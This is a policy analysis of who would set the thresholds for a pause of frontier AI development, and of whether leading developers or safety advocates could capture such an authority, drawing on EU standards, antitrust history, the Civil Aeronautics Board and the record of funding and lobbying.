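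These problems may grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by the METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic had already acknowledged in February that showing a model had not reached an earlier version of its threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

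### A threshold met by expectation

In its August report, Anthropic was less confident than before that the pace of progress hadn't yet doubled, as SiliconANGLE noted. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

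The policy allowed this because its threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic observes *or* expects. A pause authority would have good reason to use similar wording, because the models responsible for a dangerous acceleration already exist by the time anyone can measure it, and a halt that begins only then may come too late.

But an authority can't check a forecast until the period it covers has passed, and even capable independent forecasters make large errors. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. An authority that relied on his forecast would have seen little reason to prepare for a halt in 2026. Developers could block a pause by predicting that a shortage of computing power would soon slow them down, and safety advocates could justify an unwarranted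 pause by predicting an acceleration that doesn't happen. As a safeguard, the authority could require numerical, dated forecasts and give less weight to forecasters who have often been wrong in the same direction.

Anthropic's statement is evidence that a developer can admit to crossing a line, but it doesn't show how a developer would behave under a binding rule. The admission didn't stop any training run. Investors may have welcomed news that research was accelerating, and a company preparing to sell shares can face lawsuits if it leaves out a material risk. If the same statement had triggered a 30-day halt, Anthropic would have had far more reason to dispute METR's measure and keep its expectations to itself.

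### Who writes AI standards now

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that nobody disputed the need for AI guardrails and that "the dispute is over who writes them," according to The Straits Times. The European Union's AI Act offers some evidence on who writes the rules, because it leaves many technical details to other bodies.

For high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to turn the AI Act's general requirements into technical ones. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does most of this work. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, found in *Bias Baked In* (January 2025) that 55% of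 the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, and only 9% represented civil society.

The committee's procedures address part of this criticism. National standards bodies, not companies, cast the formal votes, and the Commission can refuse to give legal effect to a standard. The EU helps fund groups that represent consumers and workers in standard-setting. Supporters add that companies know from experience what a standard would require. The count also combines firms with different interests. A consultancy may profit from complicated rules that a developer would oppose, and many of the companies don't train frontier models.

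Corporate Europe Observatory's figures therefore show an opportunity for capture but don't establish that it happened, which would take evidence of a pattern of weakened standards. Still, national bodies vote only at the end of a long process, and people whose employers pay them to attend every drafting meeting can shape the text before then. A charity with one AI specialist has to miss some of those meetings.

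JTC 21's standards don't set thresholds for frontier models. For general-purpose AI, the EU published a separate code of practice in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Model providers also attended dedicated workshops with these experts, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. The Commission said it held the workshops because providers were the code's main addressees. That is a good reason to ask providers whether a test is practical, but a weaker reason to give them more access than others to decisions about how much risk the public should accept.

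The EU's finished code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers that sign its safety chapter set important thresholds themselves. They define risk levels, mostly by what a model can do, and explain which levels they consider acceptable. The European Commission's AI Office can question their choices. This lets rules adapt quickly, but the regulator starts from the developer's draft and has to find the expertise to challenge it.

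The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance on thresholds and capability tests without government involvement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its guidance has no legal force, but a new authority with few specialists might adopt it because nobody else had written anything as detailed. Developers would then have set many of the terms for a pause before the authority opened.

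### Hassabis's moving thresholds

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposed that a standards body choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that would make a model "Frontier-class". The body would regularly update these thresholds as AI improved. It would also update its safety tests, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace any that had become too easy. Developers would share models voluntarily until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

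Most of the board of Hassabis's proposed watchdog would be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The board would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Amodei's FAA-style agency, by contrast, could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

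Hassabis would have the standards body develop its first tests in consultation with the leading developers. Once it had enough expertise, it would write its own tests and keep them secret, which would prevent developers from training models to pass them. The early consultation could still have lasting effects. If the first tests measured only what developers already knew how to measure, later versions might refine those tests and never cover a danger they had missed. Hassabis sets no deadline for the body to become independent, so a shortage of staff could extend the consultation indefinitely.

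A pause threshold can't safely rise just because AI improves. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous when a more capable model appears. But if "Frontier-class" means close to the best models available, the scores needed to qualify must rise as AI improves. Rising scores make sense for deciding which companies deserve the most attention, and they spare small developers the cost of testing. If the authority also used them to decide when to order a halt, it might never order one.

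Hassabis writes that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary," but he doesn't specify who would make that judgement or what evidence would justify it. His proposal sets out a detailed procedure for choosing which models to test, but almost none for deciding when to slow down. The developers' representatives could therefore have the most influence when the body works out those missing details.

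### What only developers know

Developers have a strong case for helping to set the thresholds, because their engineers know which benchmark results come from a real ability and which from a fault in the test. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that benchmarks soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from another. A threshold written without developers' advice could stop harmless work or miss a serious danger.

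Outsiders have nonetheless contributed much of the method. Epoch AI designed the original version of the index that Anthropic uses to track its progress. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found faults in the company's survey of its own staff, including a small sample, answer options that were too coarse and questions that could bias the replies. METR also noted that Anthropic's argument left out the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Correcting the survey's faults required skill in statistics and survey design more than experience of training a frontier model.

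Industry isn't the main source of evidence in public comments on AI rules. Tran and colleagues, who studied those comments, cite a survey in which 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Universities and civil society groups could therefore influence a threshold if they can attend the meetings and see the data.

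Developers' knowledge is most valuable for establishing facts, such as how many attempts a model needed to complete a task. Independent specialists can judge whether the test was fair. Neither group has special authority to decide how large a risk of catastrophe justifies a halt, because that depends on how the public values safety against the benefits of faster progress. Engineers who choose that cut-off in a technical committee are making a political decision, though few people will recognise it as one. Nguyen and colleagues want outside money to pay for defining "safe" but would let developers help fund shared testing tools. Industry money would then support the work that developers know most about and that gives them the least freedom to influence the threshold.

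### Compute, capability or company size

How easy a threshold is to shift also depends on what it measures. Most proposals use training compute, which can show before training ends whether a model meets the threshold. A cloud provider can sometimes confirm the figure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan show how much the definition of training compute leaves open to interpretation. Developers often train models on text generated by other models, and whoever writes the rule must decide whether to count the computing power used to generate it. They must also decide whether to count the work lost when a training run fails and restarts. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate its training text. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 if both count, but falls below it if only the training does.

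Compute can also become a poor measure of danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding, partly because it spent more time reasoning about each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. They add that automated research could make the problem worse by reducing the compute needed to train capable models. A compute-based pause threshold might therefore fail because of the same acceleration it was meant to stop.

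Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the size of the company instead, measured for instance by its annual spending on AI research or computing power. A developer could try to divide the work among several affiliates or classify research as something else, but it would struggle to hide billions of dollars from its auditors. However, spending reveals little about a particular model. A small company with an efficient method could stay below the threshold, and a large one wouldn't become dangerous just by crossing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend the threshold to determine which companies the law covers, not when those companies must pause.

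| Trigger | How a developer could shift it | What limits the shifting | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Exclude some calculations; train smaller models that reason for longer | Cloud providers' records | Early warning |
| Capability | Dispute the test, the scoring or the number of attempts | Secret tests and independent repetition | Deciding when to halt |
| Company spending | Divide work among affiliates; reclassify costs | Audited accounts | Deciding whom to examine |

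An authority could use three measures together: spending to choose which companies to examine, compute to flag important training runs, and capability to decide whether to stop them. Capability is the most direct measure of the danger but also the easiest to dispute, so lobbying would probably concentrate on that threshold.

The EU's AI Act already uses both compute and capabilities to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities, and can change the threshold without a new law. This flexibility helps the rules keep up with the technology, but it also lets developers ask officials for a higher threshold after failing to get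 one from legislators.

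## Could leading developers use a pause to block rivals?

A threshold that one developer opposes may suit another. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, so some developers might want a pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). Economists had paid more attention to predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until smaller ones close, and then charges more. Predatory pricing is a gamble, because the losses come first and the later profits may never arrive. Raising competitors' costs can pay from the first day, and the competitors don't have to close. They only have to charge more or sell less, which allows the large company to raise its own price. It profits if the price at which it can sell its existing output, *p*, rises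 by more than its average cost, *AC*:

Δ*p* > Δ*AC*

Suppose a rule requires a safety audit that costs every developer about the same total amount, or $1 per customer for the leader and $5 per customer for its small competitors. If the competitors raise their prices by $4 and the leader can do the same without losing customers, the leader earns $3 more per customer than before the rule.

In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits and a startup can't. If audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them at its third-quarter rate, while a startup with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. But a startup that trains frontier models already needs far more than $20 million for computing power, so the cost of audits might not be what stops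 it.

Legislators can also protect smaller developers by scaling requirements to a developer's size. According to Ripon Advance, the July version of the FRONTIER Act did this, and one of its sponsors said it would cover only a handful of companies. But Ball warns that a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover smaller firms, which may lack the means to comply, because frontier models soon become ordinary.

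### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule that helps large companies still needs public support. In "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, explained where that support can come from, using the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial reason to help keep the bans because their lawful competitors had to close on Sundays. The two groups didn't need to cooperate.

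In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI, casting the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. Yandle's two groups had separate motives, but an AI executive can both fear a catastrophe and expect to profit from the rules meant to prevent it. Whether developers would gain from a pause depends on what it stopped, just as bootleggers gained from a ban on selling alcohol but would have been ruined by an effective ban on drinking it.

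Cigarette advertising is a closer parallel. In 1969, American tobacco companies offered to stop advertising on radio and television, and asked for an antitrust exemption to do so jointly. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971. Health campaigners had wanted the ban, but it also saved the companies money they had been spending largely to win smokers from each other, and it made new brands harder to launch. The economist Woodrow Eckard found in 1991 that the industry's concentration had been falling before the ban and then stopped falling. Frontier developers are also in an expensive race, so a joint slowdown could save them money even if every competitor survived.

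### The airline regulator that admitted nobody

The Civil Aeronautics Board shows how far a regulator can go to protect established companies. Congress created it in 1938, with the airlines' support, and gave the existing major airlines, known as trunk carriers, permanent rights to their routes. Any other company had to persuade the Board that the public needed its service, and established airlines could dispute that need at the hearings.

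In 40 years the Board never approved a new trunk carrier, as Erickson notes in The Alpena News. A Senate inquiry in the 1970s found that between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service and granted none. It did license charter companies, and after the Second World War it licensed small local airlines, mostly for routes the major airlines didn't want. In the early 1970s it largely stopped considering applications for new routes.

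This made flights between states more expensive than flights within a single large state, where the Board had no authority over fares or entry. In the mid-1970s, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, 338 miles, cost $18.75, while a flight from Boston to Washington, 399 miles, cost $41.67. Better weather and fuller aircraft in California explain part of the gap. The protected airlines didn't grow especially rich, because they competed by offering more flights and better meals, but most of them, with United the main exception, still opposed deregulation in 1978.

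The Board fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture better than the FAA does. Its decisions favoured the industry for decades at passengers' expense, and the industry argued for them case by case. Many officials sincerely believed that unlimited competition would ruin the airlines. The Board later changed course under Alfred Kahn, an economist who became its chairman in 1977, and began to open the market before Congress passed the law that eventually abolished the Board.

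The Board asked whether the market needed another airline, and existing airlines could always argue that it did not. The FAA separately decided whether an airline was safe, and flying kept getting safer after new airlines were allowed to enter. A pause authority that judged only a model's safety would give incumbents fewer grounds to object to rivals. But if it had too few evaluators, a new developer could wait a year for a review, which would keep it out much as the Board's refusal to hold hearings kept out new airlines.

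### A leader six months ahead

Suppose one developer leads another by six months of progress, measured at the leader's normal speed. The follower moves 25% faster because copying a known result is easier than finding a new one. Without any rule, the leader makes 6 months of progress in half a year and the follower makes 7.5, so the lead shrinks to 4.5 months. The table compares this with four rules that each last six months, with progress measured in the same unit.

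| Rule | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Lead afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 6 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Everyone stops developing | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Only models above the leader's present level stop | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Everyone may advance at half the leader's normal speed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Training stops, but research with existing models continues | 3 | 2 | 7 |

A complete stop benefits the leader by preserving a lead that would otherwise have shrunk by a month and a half. If the follower had been falling further behind, the same stop would have helped the follower. Whether a halt would benefit incumbents therefore depends on whether their competitors were catching up. Erickson thinks they were. He estimates that Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones and expects the gap to close unless the federal government maintains it.

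A halt that applies only above the leader's current capability level lets the follower catch up instead of blocking it. The follower reaches that level in 4.8 months and then waits. By then the leader has lost its whole lead, and its customers can buy an equally good model from someone else. It would therefore be hard to accuse a leader of proposing this rule to protect its market.

A speed limit favours the leader even if it applies equally to every developer. The lead stays at six months of progress, but the follower needs a year to reach the leader's present model instead of less than five months. A speed limit can also last much longer than a halt. The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI to set such limits. If officials applied them only to models at the frontier, followers could still catch up.

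The leader does best if a pause stops training but lets it keep using its best model for research. Its staff have a more capable assistant than the follower's staff, so they discover more during the pause and can apply what they learn as soon as training resumes. If the leader's best model is unreleased, the follower can't pay to use it. In the table, six months of this research is worth three months of normal progress to the leader and two to the follower, but these numbers are guesses. Much AI research requires experiments that involve training, so a strict ban on training could reduce both numbers to nearly zero.

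The leader would keep selling its existing models during the halt. Anthropic would take in $34 billion over six months at its third-quarter rate, and no competitor covered by the halt could release a better model to win its customers. The leader could spend the money on computers and staff to use once the halt ended. The order of reviews might also help it. If the authority took two months to review each model and started with the leader's, the follower would resume two months after the leader.

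A halt that covered only American companies would harm a leading American developer whose closest rival was Chinese. Amodei acknowledged this in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments. Such a developer would have a commercial reason, as well as a security reason, to want restrictions on Chinese models.

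The charge that leading developers want a pause to protect themselves is most plausible for a uniform speed limit, or for a training halt that leaves them free to use their best models internally. It is weaker for a complete stop and implausible for a capability line at the leader's own level. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. His proposal is therefore closer to the speed limit than to the capability line. Critics had a reason to ask who would benefit, although this doesn't show that his proposal is insincere.

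### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September, the heads of four leading developers endorsed slower development within nine hours. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right." Musk had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause but hadn't joined the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at lunchtime. Hassabis followed in the evening, adding that the details needed work.

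David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, responded that night. Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." Erickson quotes other comments in which Sacks accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers to rely on product liability to discipline AI companies.

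Sacks's dare can't separate sincere companies from cynical ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* points out that a developer that slows alone risks losing to the rest. Even a company that truly feared a catastrophe could therefore refuse to go first, especially if it thought its competitors were less careful. A better test would be to offer the leaders a rule under which they lost their lead, though even a sincere leader might object that a reckless competitor would then catch up.

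OpenAI has provided some evidence that it is sincere. Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own training, and in September he said that it wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Both decisions probably had downsides for the company. However, OpenAI paused training after an embarrassing accident, and a company can have several reasons to delay going public. OpenAI also took part in the public campaign for a slowdown. Altman told reporters that it had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that its employees and others signed.

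Other critics were more willing to believe Amodei. The technology investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long term, as Olson reported for Axios. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley pointed out that a slowdown brokered by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, partly because it would require competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does.

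Sacks and Karpf reject the same proposal for nearly opposite reasons. Sacks doesn't want the government to approve models, while Karpf wants it to impose the rules because he expects companies to capture any oversight they design themselves. A statutory authority with its own evaluators would answer much of Karpf's objection but strengthen Sacks's.

#### Who feared restrictions?

Meta had not joined the talks about a standards body. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, writes that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, compares a joint slowdown to the oil producers' cartel and doubts that such competitive executives could sustain it. Cartels often fail because each member gains by cheating. A pause authority could solve that problem for AI developers, since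 its inspectors would catch any company that secretly resumed training.

Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in his opposition, as Amodei does in his support. Meta publishes open-weight models, and a rule written by companies that sell access to closed ones could easily disadvantage it. Many other businesses use open-weight models because they are cheaper and easier to adapt, and the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft have embraced them. Olson notes that Chinese startups made most of the best open-weight models, and that some American companies use them partly to avoid depending on frontier developers that might become their competitors. China was unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown, so these users feared that American rules would lead to a ban on Chinese models.

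Such a ban could also affect American developers. Sacks had argued in July that treating Chinese open-weight models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem." ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he cited two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. American companies can run such models on their own computers without sending data to China.

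Safety is a real reason to treat open-weight models more strictly, because nobody can recall a published model or reliably stop users from removing its safeguards. Stricter treatment would benefit the developers of closed models even if they had never thought of the safety argument. An authority could limit this advantage by applying the same capability threshold to every model and requiring evidence that publishing a particular model would be dangerous. A ban based on a model's origin, or on whether its weights were public, would help incumbents much more.

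### Asking permission to cooperate

American antitrust law makes a private pause risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to produce less, courts usually condemn the agreement without asking about their motives. When cooperation may help customers, as in setting technical standards, courts weigh its effects on competition before deciding. Safety isn't an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

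AI companies therefore asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government support. By 21 September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs would need more evidence than the four executives' posts, because agreeing publicly doesn't necessarily mean they had made a binding private deal.

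*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts of varied political views. They were less harsh about the companies' motives, but most also rejected a formal exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that officials would weigh lost competition against safety benefits, which antitrust agencies aren't equipped to judge. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

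Several experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would currently challenge a plan they describe. A letter could cover a narrow agreement, such as one to share the results of tests for biological weapons. It gives less protection than an exemption, since private parties can still sue, but officials can withdraw it if the companies go beyond that plan. Ball points out that a government agency or private governance body could also pass safety information between companies that would risk breaking the law by exchanging it directly.

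A broad antitrust exemption would make the charge of blocking rivals much more plausible. Leading developers could choose the length of a slowdown, decide which models it covered and set the conditions for newcomers, and an excluded competitor could no longer challenge them under antitrust law. A pause ordered by a public authority under a statute would need little or no exemption, because a developer doesn't need to make a deal with its competitors to obey a lawful order.

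Antitrust law would not stop developers from jointly lobbying for a statute that favoured them. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws to hurt trucking companies, the Supreme Court held that competitors could lobby together for such laws even if they intended to harm others. If developers capture the law while Congress is writing it, opponents will have to stop them through politics.

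### What developers lobby for

One argument against the charge that leading developers would use a pause to block rivals is that they have the most to lose from it. This argument is strong if the pause stops sales or lets competitors catch up, but much weaker if the leaders may keep selling their existing models. Stock prices provide only limited evidence. Global markets dipped on the Monday after the four executives' statements, so investors didn't seem to expect a slowdown to be good for business in general. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares that could have shown whether investors expected the leaders to benefit.

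Developers' lobbying is better evidence, because it shows what they ask for in specific laws. They have often opposed strict rules. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill that the governor later vetoed. Anthropic asked for changes that reduced the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Companies that saw regulation mainly as a way to hold back smaller competitors would have had less reason to resist it.

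Anthropic's leaked draft bill from October fits the same pattern. Hashim reports that auditors could have certified themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them or defined what counts as a safe model. To block a dangerous model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have had to defer to the department's judgement or the auditors'. A lawyer quoted by Hashim expected auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome reviews. Small developers could probably have afforded such reviews.

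The draft would therefore have done little to raise competitors' costs and much more to protect Anthropic from the government. One provision might have favoured large companies, because it required the court to consider the harm that an order would cause to the developer and its users. That harm is greater for a company with millions of customers than for a newcomer with few. The draft also had useful provisions on security and on risks from automated research. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

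The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June proposal, which would have let the government block or reverse a release. A company's chief executive can mean what he writes while its lobbyists, who know the government has already used export controls against the company, try to limit officials' powers. Legislators should give more weight to the draft than to the proposal, because the draft's provisions could have become law.

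OpenAI has asked for more. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, it wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory pre-deployment evaluations. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, describe OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that it also backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits in September.

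| Bill | What developers have supported | What leading developers could gain | What they could lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | OpenAI backed the audits in the earlier version; Anthropic circulated a weaker bill | One national rule in place of many state rules, but only in the earlier version | Freedom to release a model the government considers dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | No clear position yet | Delays for newcomers if reviewers are scarce | Sales during each review of their own models |
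| SAFE AI Act | No clear position yet, though Amodei supports speed limits on self-improving AI | A lasting lead, if one speed limit applies to everyone | Their main source of faster progress, and protection from some lawsuits |

OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act when the bill would still have replaced many state laws. Replacing those laws would save a national company money whether or not the bill burdened anyone else. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. If OpenAI supports the revised version as firmly, critics will find it harder to attribute its support to a wish to escape state rules.

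The SAFE AI Act could provide a better test of Sacks's charge. CAISI would choose the limits, so developers would have to say which ones they want. A leader that accepted limits that applied only at the frontier would be letting its followers catch up. If the leaders supported a uniform speed limit but opposed any version that let followers catch up, that would be stronger evidence for the charge than anything they wrote in September.

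## Could safety advocates capture the authority?

Safety advocates have no market share to gain from a pause, but some have wanted one for years, and they could supply much of what a new authority would need. Suppose the authority opens in 2027 and has to hire quickly. Many applicants who understand AI policy learned it on fellowships that one foundation supports. The same foundation funds the nonprofits that lend the authority its tests and the think tanks whose research its staff read. Nearly everyone involved already believes that AI could cause a catastrophe. When a test gives an ambiguous result, they lean towards the alarming interpretation, and the authority orders a halt that the evidence doesn't support.

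Safety advocates could capture the authority without anyone being dishonest. Suppose three groups review a harmless model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it dangerous. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one case in a thousand. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, all three will be wrong in one case in ten, and officials will think that three groups have independently confirmed the danger.

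### One donor's reach

The charge reached a wide audience in October 2023 through Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The network's main funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, whose followers use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, which US law allows. The three senators who led work on AI bills for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow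 who came straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their views on AI risk and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, while also welcoming ideological diversity. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described the influence as covert, although Horizon published fellows' biographies on its website.

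Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, was less open. In April 2023 he sent several policy groups a plan for licensing AI developers and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI research the same month. Its spokesperson said Alstott wanted privacy because the document wasn't final, and that funders couldn't influence RAND's conclusions.

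Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that speculative dangers would distract Congress from bias and privacy, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. She and the other critics in Politico's coverage weren't worried about too many pauses. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. By 2025 the complaint had changed, and Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on the safety movement. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or even moratoriums, and traced much of their money to a few donors.

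The records of grants support the claim that the money is concentrated.

| Recipient | What it does | Grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Advises government on technology | $97 million | 2019–2021 |
| Epoch AI | Measures AI progress | $47.8 million | June 2022–October 2026 |
| RAND | Researches AI and biological risks, among much else | $15.5 million | April–May 2023 |
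| Horizon | Places fellows in government | $11.8 million | 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | Researches and campaigns on catastrophic risk | $11.1 million | November 2022–October 2023 |
| GovAI | Researches AI governance and trains researchers | $3 million | May 2023 |

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine of these grants, including one of $22.7 million in October 2026. They make up about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. An authority that tracked the pace of AI with Epoch AI's index would therefore rely on an organisation with one dominant donor. However, Epoch AI also earns money from contracts and says it takes no position on policy. CSET, part of Georgetown University, depended almost entirely on the same donor in its early years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. CSET told Politico it had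 complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

Horizon's figure comes from tax filings that Granted AI compiled. Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $10.9 million in 2024 from National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on money from donors whose names needn't appear in the filings. Some critics exaggerate the sums they can trace. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises a New York Post article as deceptive. The article was about a donor network that had supposedly spent $5.9 billion, but it put donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of that. Coefficient Giving also funds causes such as malaria prevention.

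A grant lets someone who already worries about AI work on the problem full time. After ten years of such grants, most of the experienced candidates for a job may share the worry, even though the grants changed no one's opinion. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)*, a notice from the couple's foundation, describes GovAI's work as including a "talent pipeline" for the field. The donors are therefore trying to influence who becomes an expert, which meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of deliberate effort. The other tests, a pattern of decisions and a loss to the public, would need evidence about what those experts went on to do.

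### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The US AI Safety Institute faced a similar complaint in March 2024, before it had tested any models. VentureBeat reported that staff at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They feared his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources and didn't say whether they worked at NIST.

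Christiano had a strong technical record. At OpenAI he pioneered work on a standard method of training models with human feedback, and he later launched the evaluation project that became METR. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called him "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But Kaushik also understood why scientists used to well-grounded measurement were uneasy about evaluating hypothetical dangers. The US Department of Commerce confirmed the appointment in April in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Axios (2024) quoted former national security adviser Susan Rice in support of his hiring, along with another defender who saw it as a sign of a neutral and balanced approach.

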